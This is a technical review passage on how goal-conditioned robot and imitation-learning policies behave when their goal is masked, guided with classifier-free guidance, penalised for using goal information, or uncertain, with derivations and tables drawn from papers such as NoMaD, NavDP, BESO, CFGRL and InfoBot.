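Some later robots accept several types of goal, so masking one may leave another in place. In *Embodiment-Agnostic Navigation Policy Trained with Visual Demonstrations*, Curtis, Azulay and Sintov (2024) randomly masked an intermediate goal during training but kept the position of the final target as an input. If their robot drives purposefully while the intermediate goal is masked, it may be heading for the final target.

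In *OmniVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model to accept positions, images and sentences as goals, alone or in combination. According to the project page, they hid some goal types during training and mask missing ones when the robot runs. The demonstrations there always supply at least one goal, so they don't show what the model does without one. In an independent test, *Less Is More* (2026) gave the model only a target position. OmniVLA avoided obstacles competitively but was much worse at reaching the target than the paper's own model. The robot still had a goal, so this test doesn't show what the model does without one either.

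Cai, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured what happens without a goal in *NavDP*. Their policy has separate tokens for a target position, a goal image and a preferred route, and its no-goal mode ignores all three. They tested it on three simulated robots in a hospital, an office and a warehouse, with 100 starting positions in each. An episode ended at the first collision or after 120 seconds. For comparison, they used NoMaD's masking technique to fine-tune ViNT and GNM, an older policy that also predicts a single path. The table gives the average episode length in seconds.

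| Policy without a goal | Dingo (wheeled) | Unitree Go2 (four-legged) | Galaxea R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM, fine-tuned with masking | 41.7 | 23.9 | 35.8 |
| ViNT, fine-tuned with masking | 33.1 | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| NoMaD, original | 61.5 | 18.2 | 20.1 |
| NoMaD, fine-tuned with depth images | 43.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| NavDP | 104.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

The gap between single-path policies and NoMaD is much smaller here than in the 2023 results. GNM lasted slightly longer than the fine-tuned NoMaD on the Galaxea robot, although NoMaD had a depth camera. Cai and colleagues attribute this to random variation between NoMaD's sampled paths, which can accumulate over many decisions and cause a collision. Sampling lets a policy choose between branches at a junction, but the robot will sometimes follow a bad sample. Fine-tuned NoMaD still explored more area than GNM on all three robots, so survival time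 alone understates what sampling contributes.

NavDP reduces this risk by generating a batch of paths and using a second network, called a critic, to choose between them. The critic receives no goal. In training, its target score for a path is

V = −(number of points within 0.5 m of an obstacle) + 0.1 × (d_end − d_start),

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Cai and colleagues write the second term as a sum of changes along the path, which reduces to the difference between its two ends. The critic therefore prefers paths that keep clear of obstacles and finish in more open space.

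NavDP explored more than twice as much area as either version of NoMaD on every robot, but this doesn't show that its masked policy steered towards places with many options. The critic would draw a robot towards the middle of a large room even if the room had only one exit. The training trips have a similar bias, because Cai and colleagues moved the points on each planned route away from nearby obstacles. They report survival time and explored area but not occupancy. Testing the masked policy's own tendencies would require turning off the critic.

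## Diffusion policies with classifier-free guidance and their unconditional part

The navigation robots NoMaD and NavDP run either with a goal or without one. Classifier-free guidance, which image generators use to make pictures follow their captions more closely, makes the goal's influence adjustable. At each denoising step, a network trained with goal dropout makes one estimate with the goal visible and one with it masked, and the sampler combines them using a guidance weight w. At w = 0 the sampler runs the unconditional policy, and at w = 1 it runs the ordinary conditional policy. Values in between blend the two, and values above 1 exaggerate the difference between them.

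An experiment at w = 0 therefore shows the default behaviour directly. Experiments with w above 1 are also informative, because guidance then pushes samples away from the default.

### How the weight works

A diffusion policy's estimate of the noise in an action amounts to an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action. The score points in the direction in which a small change makes the action more probable. Bayes' rule connects the scores of the two policies. It gives the probability that a trip had goal g, given that the robot took action a in state s:

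p(g|s,a) = π(a|s,g) p(g|s) / π(a|s).

If we take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to a, the term p(g|s) disappears because it doesn't depend on the action:

∇ log p(g|s,a) = ∇ log π(a|s,g) − ∇ log π(a|s).

A separate classifier could learn to guess the goal from the action, and its gradient could then steer the sampler. Guidance gets the same gradient by subtracting one score from the other, hence "classifier-free". It adds w times the difference to the unconditional score:

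∇ log π(a|s) + w [∇ log π(a|s,g) − ∇ log π(a|s)].

This is the score of the distribution

π_w(a|s,g) ∝ π(a|s) p(g|s,a)^w.

The formula for the distribution also works for discrete actions. Suppose a robot can turn left, go straight or turn right. Its unconditional probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its probabilities with the goal visible are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing the second set by the first gives 0.5, 1 and 4, which are proportional to p(g|s,a). At w = 2, we square these factors and multiply them by the unconditional probabilities to get 0.15, 0.30 and 1.60. Dividing these by their total, 2.05, gives the probabilities in the table.

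| w | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The target is also proportional to π(a|s)^(1−w) π(a|s,g)^w. When w > 1, the exponent on the unconditional policy is negative, so for a given π(a|s,g), an action gets less weight the more likely it is without a goal. If a robot often stops at junctions when its goal is masked, but less often when its goal is a particular room, strong guidance towards that room will make it stop even less often than the ordinary conditional policy does. Someone who sees the robot only at w = 3 can't work out how it behaves without a goal.

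Another way to arrive at π_w is to look for the policy that maximises, in each state,

w E[log p(g|s,a)] − KL(π ‖ π(·|s)),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy departs from the unconditional one. The default is an anchor here, and a higher w makes it more worthwhile to move away from it.

If the operator masks the goal properly, the two estimates in the formula are identical and w has no effect. If the operator instead supplies a meaningless goal without masking it, the sampler multiplies that goal's effect on the network's estimate by w. An input that barely disturbs the ordinary policy could therefore disturb a strongly guided one quite a lot.

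In the nine-square maze, any guidance weight w above 0 would give the same target behaviour, because every recorded trip took the shortest route and so p(g|s,a) is 0 for every wrong turn. The exact weight only matters where recorded trips to the same goal differed.

### Why the sampler misses its target

The derivation above assumes a clean action, but the action is noisy during most of sampling. At each noise level, the correct score for π_w depends on the average of p(g|s,a)^w over the clean actions that could have produced the current noisy one. The guidance formula instead averages p(g|s,a) and then raises the result to the power w. The two calculations always agree at w = 0 and w = 1 but generally differ at other weights.

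A simple case has an exact solution. Suppose an action is a single number, and the unconditional and conditional policies are Gaussians with the same mean and variances of 1 and 1/2. At w = 2, the target has variance 1/3. A deterministic sampler that starts from almost pure noise and takes very small steps produces variance 1/4 instead, so the sampled actions are too concentrated even though both scores are exact.

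In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) list exact sampling among the idealised assumptions behind their theory. In one experiment, they labelled each action as either at least as good as the policy's average or worse, then guided towards the "good" label. The corresponding factor is 0 or 1, so raising it to any power w above 0 leaves it unchanged, and in theory the target stays the same. But they found that changing w could improve performance, so some of the effect of guidance must come from the sampler or from errors in the network.

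This problem doesn't affect the default. At w = 0 the sampler uses the unconditional score alone, so it has only the ordinary errors of a learned diffusion model.

### Running the unconditional policy in a kitchen

Reuss, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Imitation Learning using Score-based Diffusion Policies*, ran such a policy at w = 0. Their system, BESO, learns from demonstrations without rewards, and the guided version hides the goal in 10% of training examples. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm does kitchen tasks such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle or switching on a light. Each of the 566 human demonstrations contains four tasks, and each goal used in testing also specifies four. In the other experiment, the arm pushes two blocks into two target squares.

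Both benchmarks have one score that counts any available task completed and another that counts only the requested ones. The maximum is 4 in the kitchen and 1 for the blocks. Each figure in the table is an average over ten training runs with 100 trials each.

| Version of BESO | Kitchen, any task | Kitchen, requested tasks | Blocks, any target | Blocks, requested targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal always visible in training | 3.98 | 3.75 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
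| Trained with goal dropout and guided | 3.98 | 3.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

When Reuss and colleagues set w to 0, the policy still scored highly for completing tasks but poorly for completing the requested ones. They describe its behaviour as random rollouts. The arm kept doing kitchen tasks rather than waiting in a neutral position for a goal, which fits the earlier argument that a masked imitation learner blends goal-directed trajectories.

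The low score for requested tasks should be compared with chance, not with zero. The kitchen has seven tasks, so a policy that completed four of them at random would complete an average of about 2.3 of any four requested ones. Reuss and colleagues write that the unconditional policy aims for a high reward, but the reward is only the benchmark's count of completed tasks, which played no part in training. A policy that copies people who complete four tasks will score well on that count without seeking reward.

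In the kitchen, the guided version of BESO completed 0.51 unrequested tasks per trial, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary version. The two versions differ in both training and sampling, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the extra unrequested tasks. In NoMaD, by contrast, masking the goal in half the training examples didn't measurably reduce performance at reaching goals.

*Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) describes goal-free behaviour in the same kitchen in more detail. Its policies have no goal input. In theory, the best fit to the demonstrations is the same as for BESO's unconditional part, although the networks and training differ.

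Without a goal, one policy opened the microwave first in 62% of runs, moved the kettle first in 30% and turned on the bottom burner first in 7%. These rates were close to the human figures of 58%, 32% and 10%.

They also compared the states that the policies visited with those in the human demonstrations, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. A random subset of 100 human demonstrations was 0.22 from the full set. A diffusion policy with a transformer network was 0.34 away, and the same network trained on squared error was 0.40 away. The diffusion policy's occupancy was therefore fairly close to the human one, as expected from the occupancy result in the maze section. The policy completed four tasks in 77% of runs, against 98% for people, so failed runs probably account for some of the remaining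 gap.

The way the sampler picks an action also affects behaviour. In one variant, Pearce and colleagues drew 100 actions at each step and executed the one in the most crowded part of the sample. The share of runs with four completed tasks rose to 89%, but the distance from the human states also rose, to 0.42. They interpret this as the policy tending to favour a smaller set of task sequences. Two robots with the same unconditional policy can therefore behave differently if one samples from it and the other always takes a typical action.

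### When the goal makes a difference

Reuss and colleagues found that modest guidance worked best, with a weight of 2 for the blocks and 1.25 for both the kitchen and CALVIN, a harder benchmark in which the robot works from camera images. Higher weights reduced performance where actions had many dimensions. They hypothesize that guidance from the goal is crucial only at the steps where the policy selects its next task.

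One run from Pearce and colleagues shows how this could work, even though their policy had no goal. They sampled 200 actions at each time step. At the start, the actions formed two groups, one for reaching towards the kettle and one for the microwave. By step 11 the arm was moving towards the kettle and only one group remained. Two groups appeared again at step 87, when the kettle was in place, and by step 96 the arm was moving towards the bottom burner.

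While the arm is gripping the kettle, its movements depend little on the goal, so the conditional and unconditional scores should be nearly the same and guidance should have almost no effect. Any difference between the network's two estimates there is mostly error, which a high w multiplies. This would explain why strong guidance can damage precise movements while helping at decision states. The explanation is plausible, but Reuss and colleagues did not test it by varying w from step to step.

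### Stronger guidance as policy improvement

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary conditional policy, which imitates the demonstrations, including any poor routes to the goal. Frans and colleagues, who call their method CFGRL, argue that guidance with w above 1 can improve on such data.

Their theorem starts from a reference policy and its advantage function A(s,a). The advantage is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the reference policy, minus the expected return from following the reference policy from the start. Multiplying the reference policy's action probabilities by f(A) and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a new policy. If f is bounded and nonnegative, and never decreases as A increases, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

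The proof has two steps. First, in any one state, f(A) and the value of the action rise together, so giving more weight to actions with a high f(A) cannot lower the average value. Using the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one is therefore at least as good as using the old one throughout. Second, by a standard result in reinforcement learning, if this is true in every state, using the new policy all the time is also at least as good.

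To apply this to goals, Frans and colleagues use the fact that imitation on relabelled trips gives

π(a|s,g) ∝ π(a|s) Q(s,a,g).

Here Q is the discounted chance of being at the goal after taking action a and then following the unconditional policy. The ordinary goal-conditioned policy therefore already improves on the unconditional one, and guidance raises the factor Q to the power w. No network has to learn Q, because it is a factor in the ratio between the two policies.

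The factor can be read as Q if the recorded trips came from a policy that depended only on the current state. If the people or robots making the trips had hidden goals, what followed an action in the logs may differ from what would follow it under the unconditional policy, as it did in the maze. The theorem doesn't directly cover such data.

More importantly for anyone choosing a weight, the theorem compares each guided policy only with w = 0, so it doesn't prove that w = 3 is better than w = 1. Suppose a robot can take a lift, which reaches the goal half the time, or a corridor that forks. The recorded trips took the lift and the corridor equally often. Of those that reached the fork, 40% turned towards the goal and the rest took a branch that never leads there. If we ignore discounting, Q is 0.5 for the lift and 0.4 for the corridor.

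| w | Chance of taking the lift | Chance of taking the right turn at the fork | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 56% | 100% | 72% |
| 3 | 66% | 100% | 67% |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The corridor looks worse because Q is calculated for a robot that wanders at the fork, as the default policy does. Any guidance fixes the turn at the fork, which makes the corridor the better choice. But the first decision still uses the old estimate, so stronger guidance pushes the robot towards the lift. All the guided policies beat the default, as the theorem requires, but w = 1 beats w = 3 even with perfect networks and sampling.

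In practice, higher weights often helped. Frans and colleagues tested simulated robots on 24 goal-reaching tasks from the OGBench benchmark, with w = 3 throughout. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached the goal for some of the tasks, and the average over all 24.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, medium maze | 1 | 66 | 77 |
| Point robot, giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
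| Point robot, maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Robot arm and one cube, from images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Robot arm and two cubes, from images | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Average of all 24 tasks | 3 | 17 | 22 |

Success was higher at w = 3 than at w = 1 on 17 tasks, lower on three and the same on four, although several differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Frans and colleagues also tried a range of weights and found that performance generally rose with w but sometimes fell after a certain point. They suspect that the policy had moved too far from the data. The lift example suggests another possible cause.

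The w = 0 column comes from networks trained without goals, which Frans and colleagues treat as equivalent to CFGRL at w = 0. These policies rarely reached the goal, as we would expect without information about it. Success rates don't show where the robots went instead, since a robot that stayed in the middle of the maze and one that visited the wrong corners would both score zero.

### When guidance favours unusual actions

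Pearce and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about guidance. They hid the observation of the kitchen, rather than a goal, in 10% of training examples, and then amplified the difference between the policy with that observation and the policy without it. The table converts their guidance weights to the scale used above, where a weight of 1 gives the ordinary policy.

| w | Runs with four tasks completed | Runs that began with the bottom burner |
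|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 7% |
| 2 | 61% | 13% |
| 5 | 45% | 17% |
| 9 | 8% | 25% |

Only 10% of the human demonstrations began with the bottom burner, but strong guidance made that choice much more common. At w = 9, about a quarter of runs did not begin with any of the three tasks that people started with.

Pearce and colleagues explain the effect with a small grid world. The agent starts in a corridor, reaches a junction on its first step and leaves it on its second. At the junction it goes straight in 90% of demonstrations and turns right in 10%. Everywhere else it always goes straight. Guidance on the observation multiplies each action's overall frequency p(a) by p(o|a)^w, where p(o|a) is the probability that the agent was observing o when it took action a. The agent turns right only at the junction, so p(junction|right) is 1. It goes straight at other positions too, so p(junction|straight)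 is 0.31.

Under the guidance formula, the chance of a right turn at the junction increases from 10% at w = 1 to 26% at w = 2 and 54% at w = 3. This happens because the right turn is more distinctive than going straight, not because it is better.

These results are compatible with those of Frans and colleagues because the two methods subtract different things. In goal guidance, both policies are conditioned on the current state, so the subtraction cancels how common an action is in that state and leaves p(g|s,a), the evidence that the action leads to the goal. In observation guidance, the subtraction cancels how common the action is across all states. This leaves p(o|a), which measures how distinctive the action is of the observation and has no connection to success. The improvement theorem requires a factor that never falls as the advantage rises, and p(o|a) doesn't meet that requirement.

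"Unconditional" also means different things in these papers. In BESO and CFGRL at w = 0, the policy receives the current observation but not the goal. The corresponding setting for Pearce and colleagues would remove the observation too, so the policy would give the same distribution of actions in every state. Their ordinary policy, at w = 1, resembles BESO at w = 0.

Goal guidance can still favour rare actions. In the worked example at the start, it raised the probability of a right turn from 10% to 78%. That is desirable if right turns lead to the goal more often. But a network has few examples of a rare action to learn from, so its estimates of the action's probability with and without the goal may be poor, and guidance raises their ratio to the power w. In that case, Pearce and colleagues' objection applies to goals too, for a different reason.

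### Guiding plans and finished policies

*Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Decision Diffuser, which applies guidance to a plan instead of a single action. The diffusion model generates a sequence of future states, and a second network predicts the action that would take the robot from the current state to the next one. The robot takes that action and then replans. The condition can be a desired return, a skill or a constraint, and a dummy value replaces it for the unconditional estimate. Pearce and colleagues distinguish their negative result from this type of guidance, which they note can help enforce such conditions.

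Ajay and colleagues use guidance because their data include poor trajectories, which a model conditioned without guidance would copy. The same Bayes' rule argument lets them combine conditions. If two conditions are independent given the trajectory, the sampler can start from the unconditional score and add, for each condition, the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. In their example, some training trajectories end inside a large circle and others end outside a smaller circle within it. By combining the two conditions, the model can generate trajectories that end in the ring between the circles.

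With w = 0, this kind of planner should behave more coherently than the masked maze robot that turned round in the middle squares. The model generates several future states together, so each plan should resemble part of a real trip. The robot replans after every step, but the model receives a short history of states, which should help the robot keep its direction, as remembering one square did in the maze. The Decision Diffuser also reduces the random noise during sampling, which would favour the most common trips.

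Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, compared guided and unguided behaviour directly. They started with a diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They wanted the pusher to move clockwise when it was near the head of the T, a condition not used to train the network.

The two extra scores are calculated directly from the demonstrations. Each recorded action pulls the noisy action towards itself, more strongly when the recorded situation and action are similar to the current ones. One score uses all the demonstrations, and the other leaves out the counter-clockwise movements. The sampler adds w times the difference between them to the network's score, so setting w = 0 leaves the network's score unchanged.

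| Policy | Follows the requested direction | Average share of target covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, w = 0 | No | 90% |
| Guided network | Yes | 88% |
| Policy built only from the filtered demonstrations | Yes | 79% |

As in the kitchen, the unguided policy acted competently but did not follow the request. However, the block's target never changed, so at w = 0 the network still had a task and lacked only an instruction about how to do it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a missing preference, whereas BESO at w = 0 had no information about which tasks to do.

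## Policies trained to use little goal information

Guidance with w above 1 gives the goal more influence than it had in training. Another line of research reduces the goal's influence by penalizing the policy during training for using goal information. The penalty pushes the policy to act the same way for different goals wherever this loses little reward, so the policy stays close to its goal-free base policy.

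These policies always have a goal, so they give only indirect evidence about behaviour without one. But they show where a policy needs its goal, and which routes it takes when training penalises using the goal.

### Goal information in bits

Suppose an observer knows where a robot is and sees its next move. The mutual information I(A;G|S) is the average number of bits by which the move reduces the observer's uncertainty about the goal.

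Within one state, mutual information compares the joint probability of a goal and an action with the product of their separate probabilities. The joint probability is p(g|s) π(a|s,g), so p(g|s) cancels and leaves

I(A;G|S) = E[log₂ (π(a|s,g) / π₀(a|s))], where π₀(a|s) = Σ_g p(g|s) π(a|s,g).

For a given state and goal, the average of this logarithm over the policy's actions is the KL divergence between the goal-conditioned policy and the base policy π₀. Goal information is therefore this divergence averaged over states and goals. The base policy is the same mixture that an imitation learner gets from goal dropout.

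At a four-way junction with four equally likely goals, one down each exit, a robot that knows its goal takes the correct exit with probability 1. The base policy takes that exit with probability 1/4, so the robot needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits of goal information at the junction. In a corridor that the robot must follow whatever its goal, both probabilities are 1, so it needs log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

If the base policy instead weights goals by their overall frequency p(g), the average divergence can be larger than the goal information. In the nine-square maze, the goal information on ordinary trips is 1 bit per move, but the average divergence from this base policy is 1.21 bits.

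Training maximises reward minus β times the goal information used, so a larger β penalises information more heavily. Suppose the robot makes one choice at the four-way junction and gets a reward of 1 for the correct exit and 0 for any other. The best policy multiplies each exit's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward for that exit, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the penalty measures information in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), the robot takes the correct exit 95% of the time at β = 0.25, using 1.6 bits. At β = 1 it takes the correct exit 48% of the time, using 0.17 bits.

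A still higher penalty on goal information makes the robot ignore its goal almost completely, but doesn't make it wait at the junction, because each exit is correct a quarter of the time and waiting is never rewarded. In longer tasks, a policy penalized too heavily to use any goal information faces the same problem as one whose goal is hidden, and the best solution may be to search for the goal.

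### Delaying the choice between goals

van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, calculated policies that trade goal information against reward in a grid of six connected rooms. Every free square in the rooms was an equally likely goal, and the agent could move in four directions. With half the information that the best policy needed, it could still achieve close to 90% of the maximum performance.

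They then mapped how much goal information the best policy used in each square. It generally used more in central squares than in remote squares or near walls, because the goal could lie in any direction from the middle of the grid but usually lay inwards from the edge. Walls also reduced the number of useful moves, so the policy often used less information in doorways than in the squares next to them. The local peaks were in front of doorways, especially where routes between different doorways crossed.

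When several first moves are equally good for the current goal, the penalty on goal information favours one that also suits many other goals. If going north is optimal for every goal and going east for only some, the agent goes north and postpones the choice. Van Dijk and colleagues describe this as keeping as many options open as possible, and compare it to empowerment, a measure of how much observable control an agent has over its surroundings.

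This comes close to the conjecture that policies head for states with many options, but the agent still has a goal. At maximum performance, it keeps options open only when this doesn't delay its arrival, so it doesn't detour through the centre or stop there. Central squares require a lot of goal information, which the agent is trained to use sparingly, so this requirement gives it no reason to stay there.

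In his thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, van Dijk (2013) measured where such an agent spends its time. In a larger grid of rooms, identifying a goal took 9.4 bits, but the best policy with the least goal information used an average of 1.06 bits per move, where the maximum with four actions is 2. The agent's time was concentrated on a lattice of squares in line with the doorways. A policy that chose at random between equally good moves didn't show the same concentration.

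The penalty therefore changed occupancy by merging trips to different goals onto the same paths. These squares resemble crossing points, which many routes pass through. The result doesn't show that they are close to the goals on average, or that the agent would stay on them without a goal.

van Dijk also tracked when the agent needed goal information that its earlier moves had not used. An agent that is leaving a room needs to know which door to take. Once it is through the door, it can discard that information and consider where in the next room the goal is. Doorways therefore had high values for both new and discarded information. At crossings between doorways, the agent needed new information but had little to discard.

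He treats these as two kinds of natural subgoal. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), Van Dijk and Polani had already used states that require new goal information to divide tasks into parts. Their method automatically built a hierarchical policy around these states.

### Hiding a goal and revealing it

The same quantity measures how easily someone watching the agent can guess its goal. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent, Alice, either to hide her goal from a second agent, Bob, by subtracting this quantity from her reward, or to reveal her goal by adding it. Alice trained alone, without a model of Bob. In two simple games, Bob then earned more reward if Alice had learned to reveal her goal and less if she had learned to hide it.

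The method can also use I(S;G), the information that Alice's location gives about her goal, which can differ greatly from the information in her actions. Suppose a corridor leads only to the kitchen. Once Alice is in it, her location already reveals her goal. Walking forward reveals nothing new, so her action information there is 0 bits. A policy can therefore stay very close to its base policy in most states and still take completely different routes to different goals.

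### How InfoBot learns a default

In *INFOBOT*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to deep reinforcement learning in unfamiliar mazes. In their network, an encoder turns the state and goal into a random code Z, and a decoder chooses an action from Z and the state. All goal information has to pass through Z, so limiting the goal information in Z also limits how much the action can reveal about the goal.

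Calculating the average code over all goals is often impractical, so the experiments used the standard normal distribution as the default code in every state. The penalty is the KL divergence between the encoder's output and this distribution. On average, the penalty is at least as large as the true goal information, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on that information.

InfoBot therefore has no separate network for the default policy. An experimenter could run that policy by drawing Z from the standard normal distribution and passing it to the decoder, but Goyal and colleagues did not test this. They write that the agent "never actually follows the default policy" directly. Their results cover only policies that have a goal and are trained to use little information about it. By contrast, as Strouse and colleagues explain, a 2017 method by Whye Teh and colleagues keeps the policies for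 individual goals close to a base policy distilled from them.

A large divergence from the default marks a decision state. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze, where the agent starts at the bottom and the goal is at one end of the top. Only the junction is a decision state, because the best move depends on the goal only there. A method that looks for squares on rewarding routes could select every square, since each is on a route to a goal.

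Because the default code is fixed, a high score alone doesn't prove that the goal matters in a state. The encoder could give the same unusual code for every goal there, and Z would then diverge from the standard normal distribution while carrying no goal information, although training discourages this.

### What the trained agents did

In one set of mazes, nine rooms formed a grid. The agent started in the central room and had to find an object in one of the outer rooms. It trained in rooms of 3 × 3 squares, and Goyal and colleagues then tested it in larger rooms without an exploration bonus.

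| Agent | Success, 5 × 5 rooms | Success, 8 × 8 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot without the information penalty | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The version without the penalty had the same architecture, so the improvement came from the penalty. In another test, agents were trained in a 6 × 6 maze with dead ends and then moved to an 11 × 11 one. InfoBot reached the goal in 64% of trials in the larger maze, compared with 47% for the best alternative, which rewarded curiosity.

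The same penalty produced different habits in different mazes. In the grid of nine rooms, InfoBot stayed near the middle of each room and went straight from doorway to doorway. In a chain of rooms, it followed the walls. Goyal and colleagues relate both habits to what the agent could see. In the nine-room maze, its view was 7 × 7 squares, large enough in training to check a whole room for the object from the middle. In the chain, it saw only 3 × 3 squares, and following a wall was a reliable way through. The layouts also differed, so the size of the view may not be the only cause.

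### Rewarding visits to decision states

InfoBot's preference for decision states comes from a second stage of training, with a new policy. Goyal and colleagues froze the encoder, discarded the decoder and gave the new policy the reward

r + β D(s,g) / √c(s),

where r is the ordinary reward, D(s,g) is the encoder's divergence from the default code, and c(s) is a count of visits to the state. In the first stage, the divergence was a cost. Here it is a bonus, so the new policy earns extra reward for reaching places where the first policy needed its goal.

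The visit count keeps the agent from pursuing the bonus indefinitely at the expense of the task. For the same divergence, the hundredth visit to a state yields only about a tenth of the bonus that the first did, so the agent soon gets more from looking for new junctions than from staying at one.

For this test, the encoder was trained on chains of two rooms, and the new policies on chains of three or five. The table compares the bonus with several other ways of encouraging exploration.

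| What the agent earns extra reward for | Success, three rooms | Success, five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Learning how the environment works (VIME) | 54% | 0% |
| Visiting states it has rarely visited | 95% | 0% |
| Encountering things it predicted badly | 95% | 54% |
| Visiting decision states, with the count | 90% | 85% |

The comparison with the bonus for rarely visited states is the most informative, because that bonus uses the same formula without the divergence D(s,g). With five rooms, including the divergence raised success from 0% to 85%. Goyal and colleagues tried five penalty weights in each environment and reported the one that improved results most, so the 85% figure may be somewhat high.

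The experiment shows that decision states are useful landmarks for exploring a new maze. It doesn't show that a policy seeks them by default, because the experimenters gave the agent a bonus for visiting them. Computing the bonus also requires a goal, since D(s,g) depends on g.

### When location is also expensive to use

In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that knows its goal but is penalized for using information about its own location. For each goal separately, they measure how far the agent's choice in each state departs from its average choice across the states it visits, then add this up over the whole trip. The default is therefore a single mix of actions that the agent uses everywhere. This resembles the fully unconditional policy that Pearce and colleagues subtracted in the kitchen experiments.

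In an open grid, such an agent can easily reach a corner. If it keeps trying to move up and right, the walls stop it from overshooting, and it ends in the top right corner from any starting square. To stop in the middle, it must know when it has arrived or which way to correct its course. In a 5 × 5 grid, an almost optimal trip from the centre to a corner used 1.42 bits of information, while the reverse trip used 5.42.

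When using information was penalised more heavily, corners became useful intermediate stops. In one 7 × 7 example, the goal was diagonally next to the middle square and the agent started on the far side of the grid. The plan with the lowest penalty took it past the goal's neighbourhood to a corner, then back along the diagonal. When Archer and colleagues counted the intermediate squares on low-penalty routes between all pairs of squares, corners appeared most often, and edges and diagonals were also common. Mountaineers do something similar in fog when they aim to one side of their destination, then follow a fence to it.

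These results suggest that a shortage of information does not generally drive agents to the middle of a space. They also show that which squares are central depends on how one measures distance. The corners of this grid are the farthest squares from most others in steps, but they become more central when the measure also includes information and weights it heavily enough.

The preference for corners depends on the rules of the grid. An agent that bumps into a wall loses only one time step, and Archer and colleagues note that a much larger penalty would make it avoid walls and corners. Their comparison of routes also leaves out the overhead of switching policies at the corner, which could cancel some of the savings.

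## Agents that must act before the goal is known

An agent can start with several possible goals, a probability for each, and good reason to expect more information, as a taxi driver does between fares. In this case, theory predicts that the agent will wait somewhere central, and engineers have built a robot arm that moves to such a place. The prediction depends on the agent's assumptions about when it will learn its goal.

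### Weighing each action by every possible goal

Let b(g) be the agent's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to goal g. Let Q(s,a,g) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for goal g. A simple rule is to pick the action with the highest

Σ_g b(g) Q(s,a,g).

Researchers call this rule QMDP or hindsight optimization. A planner can calculate the Q-values for each goal separately, as if it knew the goal, so the rule is practical even when the full problem is too hard to solve.

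In the nine-square maze, each of the four ends has a 1/4 probability of being the goal. If the robot stays at the hub for one step, every possible goal is still two steps away, so at γ = 0.9 staying scores 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729. If it moves into an arm, one possible goal is one step away and the other three are three steps away, so moving scores 0.9 × (0.9 + 3 × 0.9³)/4 = 0.695. The robot waits because staying scores higher. From a middle square, stepping inwards scores 0.729 and stepping outwards scores 0.668, so a robot that starts there goes to the hub first.

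The robot stops waiting at the hub and enters an arm once new evidence raises the probability that the goal is at that arm's end above γ/(1 + γ), which is about 47% here. This threshold is always below one half, so the robot never waits at the hub if the goal is equally likely to be at either of only two ends.

The rule compares only the squares the robot can reach in one step. At γ = 0.5, the ends have the highest average value, but a robot that starts at the hub stays there because staying scores 0.125 and moving scores 0.109. A robot that starts in a middle square moves outwards to the end. An experimenter who lowers γ to test whether a robot compares average values should therefore start it in a middle square.

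### Waiting for information that never comes

The rule assumes that the robot will know its goal by the next step. The score of 0.729 is correct if someone announces the goal then. Otherwise, the robot repeats the calculation, gets the same answer and stays at the hub forever. Staying there is then worth 0, whereas touring the ends is worth 0.48.

The rule overestimates because it averages the results of a separate best plan for each goal. A robot that doesn't know its goal has to use one plan π for all of them, and

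max_π Σ_g b(g) V^π(s,g) ≤ Σ_g b(g) max_π V^π(s,g).

At the hub, the right-hand side is 0.81, but if nobody announces the goal, the left-hand side is only the tour's 0.48.

The rule also gives the robot no reason to seek information. Suppose it can radio its operator from the hub and learn the goal, which takes one step and reduces its reward by 0.01. Asking is worth 0.719, much more than touring the ends. But the rule scores staying at 0.729, as if the robot would learn the goal without asking, so the robot never asks.

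### A robot arm that helps before it knows the target

This assumption is more reasonable when a person is steering, because each joystick movement gives some evidence about the target. In shared autonomy, a person and a program control a robot together. Many earlier programs predicted the person's goal and helped only once they were confident. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) used the belief-weighted rule to help with all the possible goals at once. Its program works with costs instead of rewards, so it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

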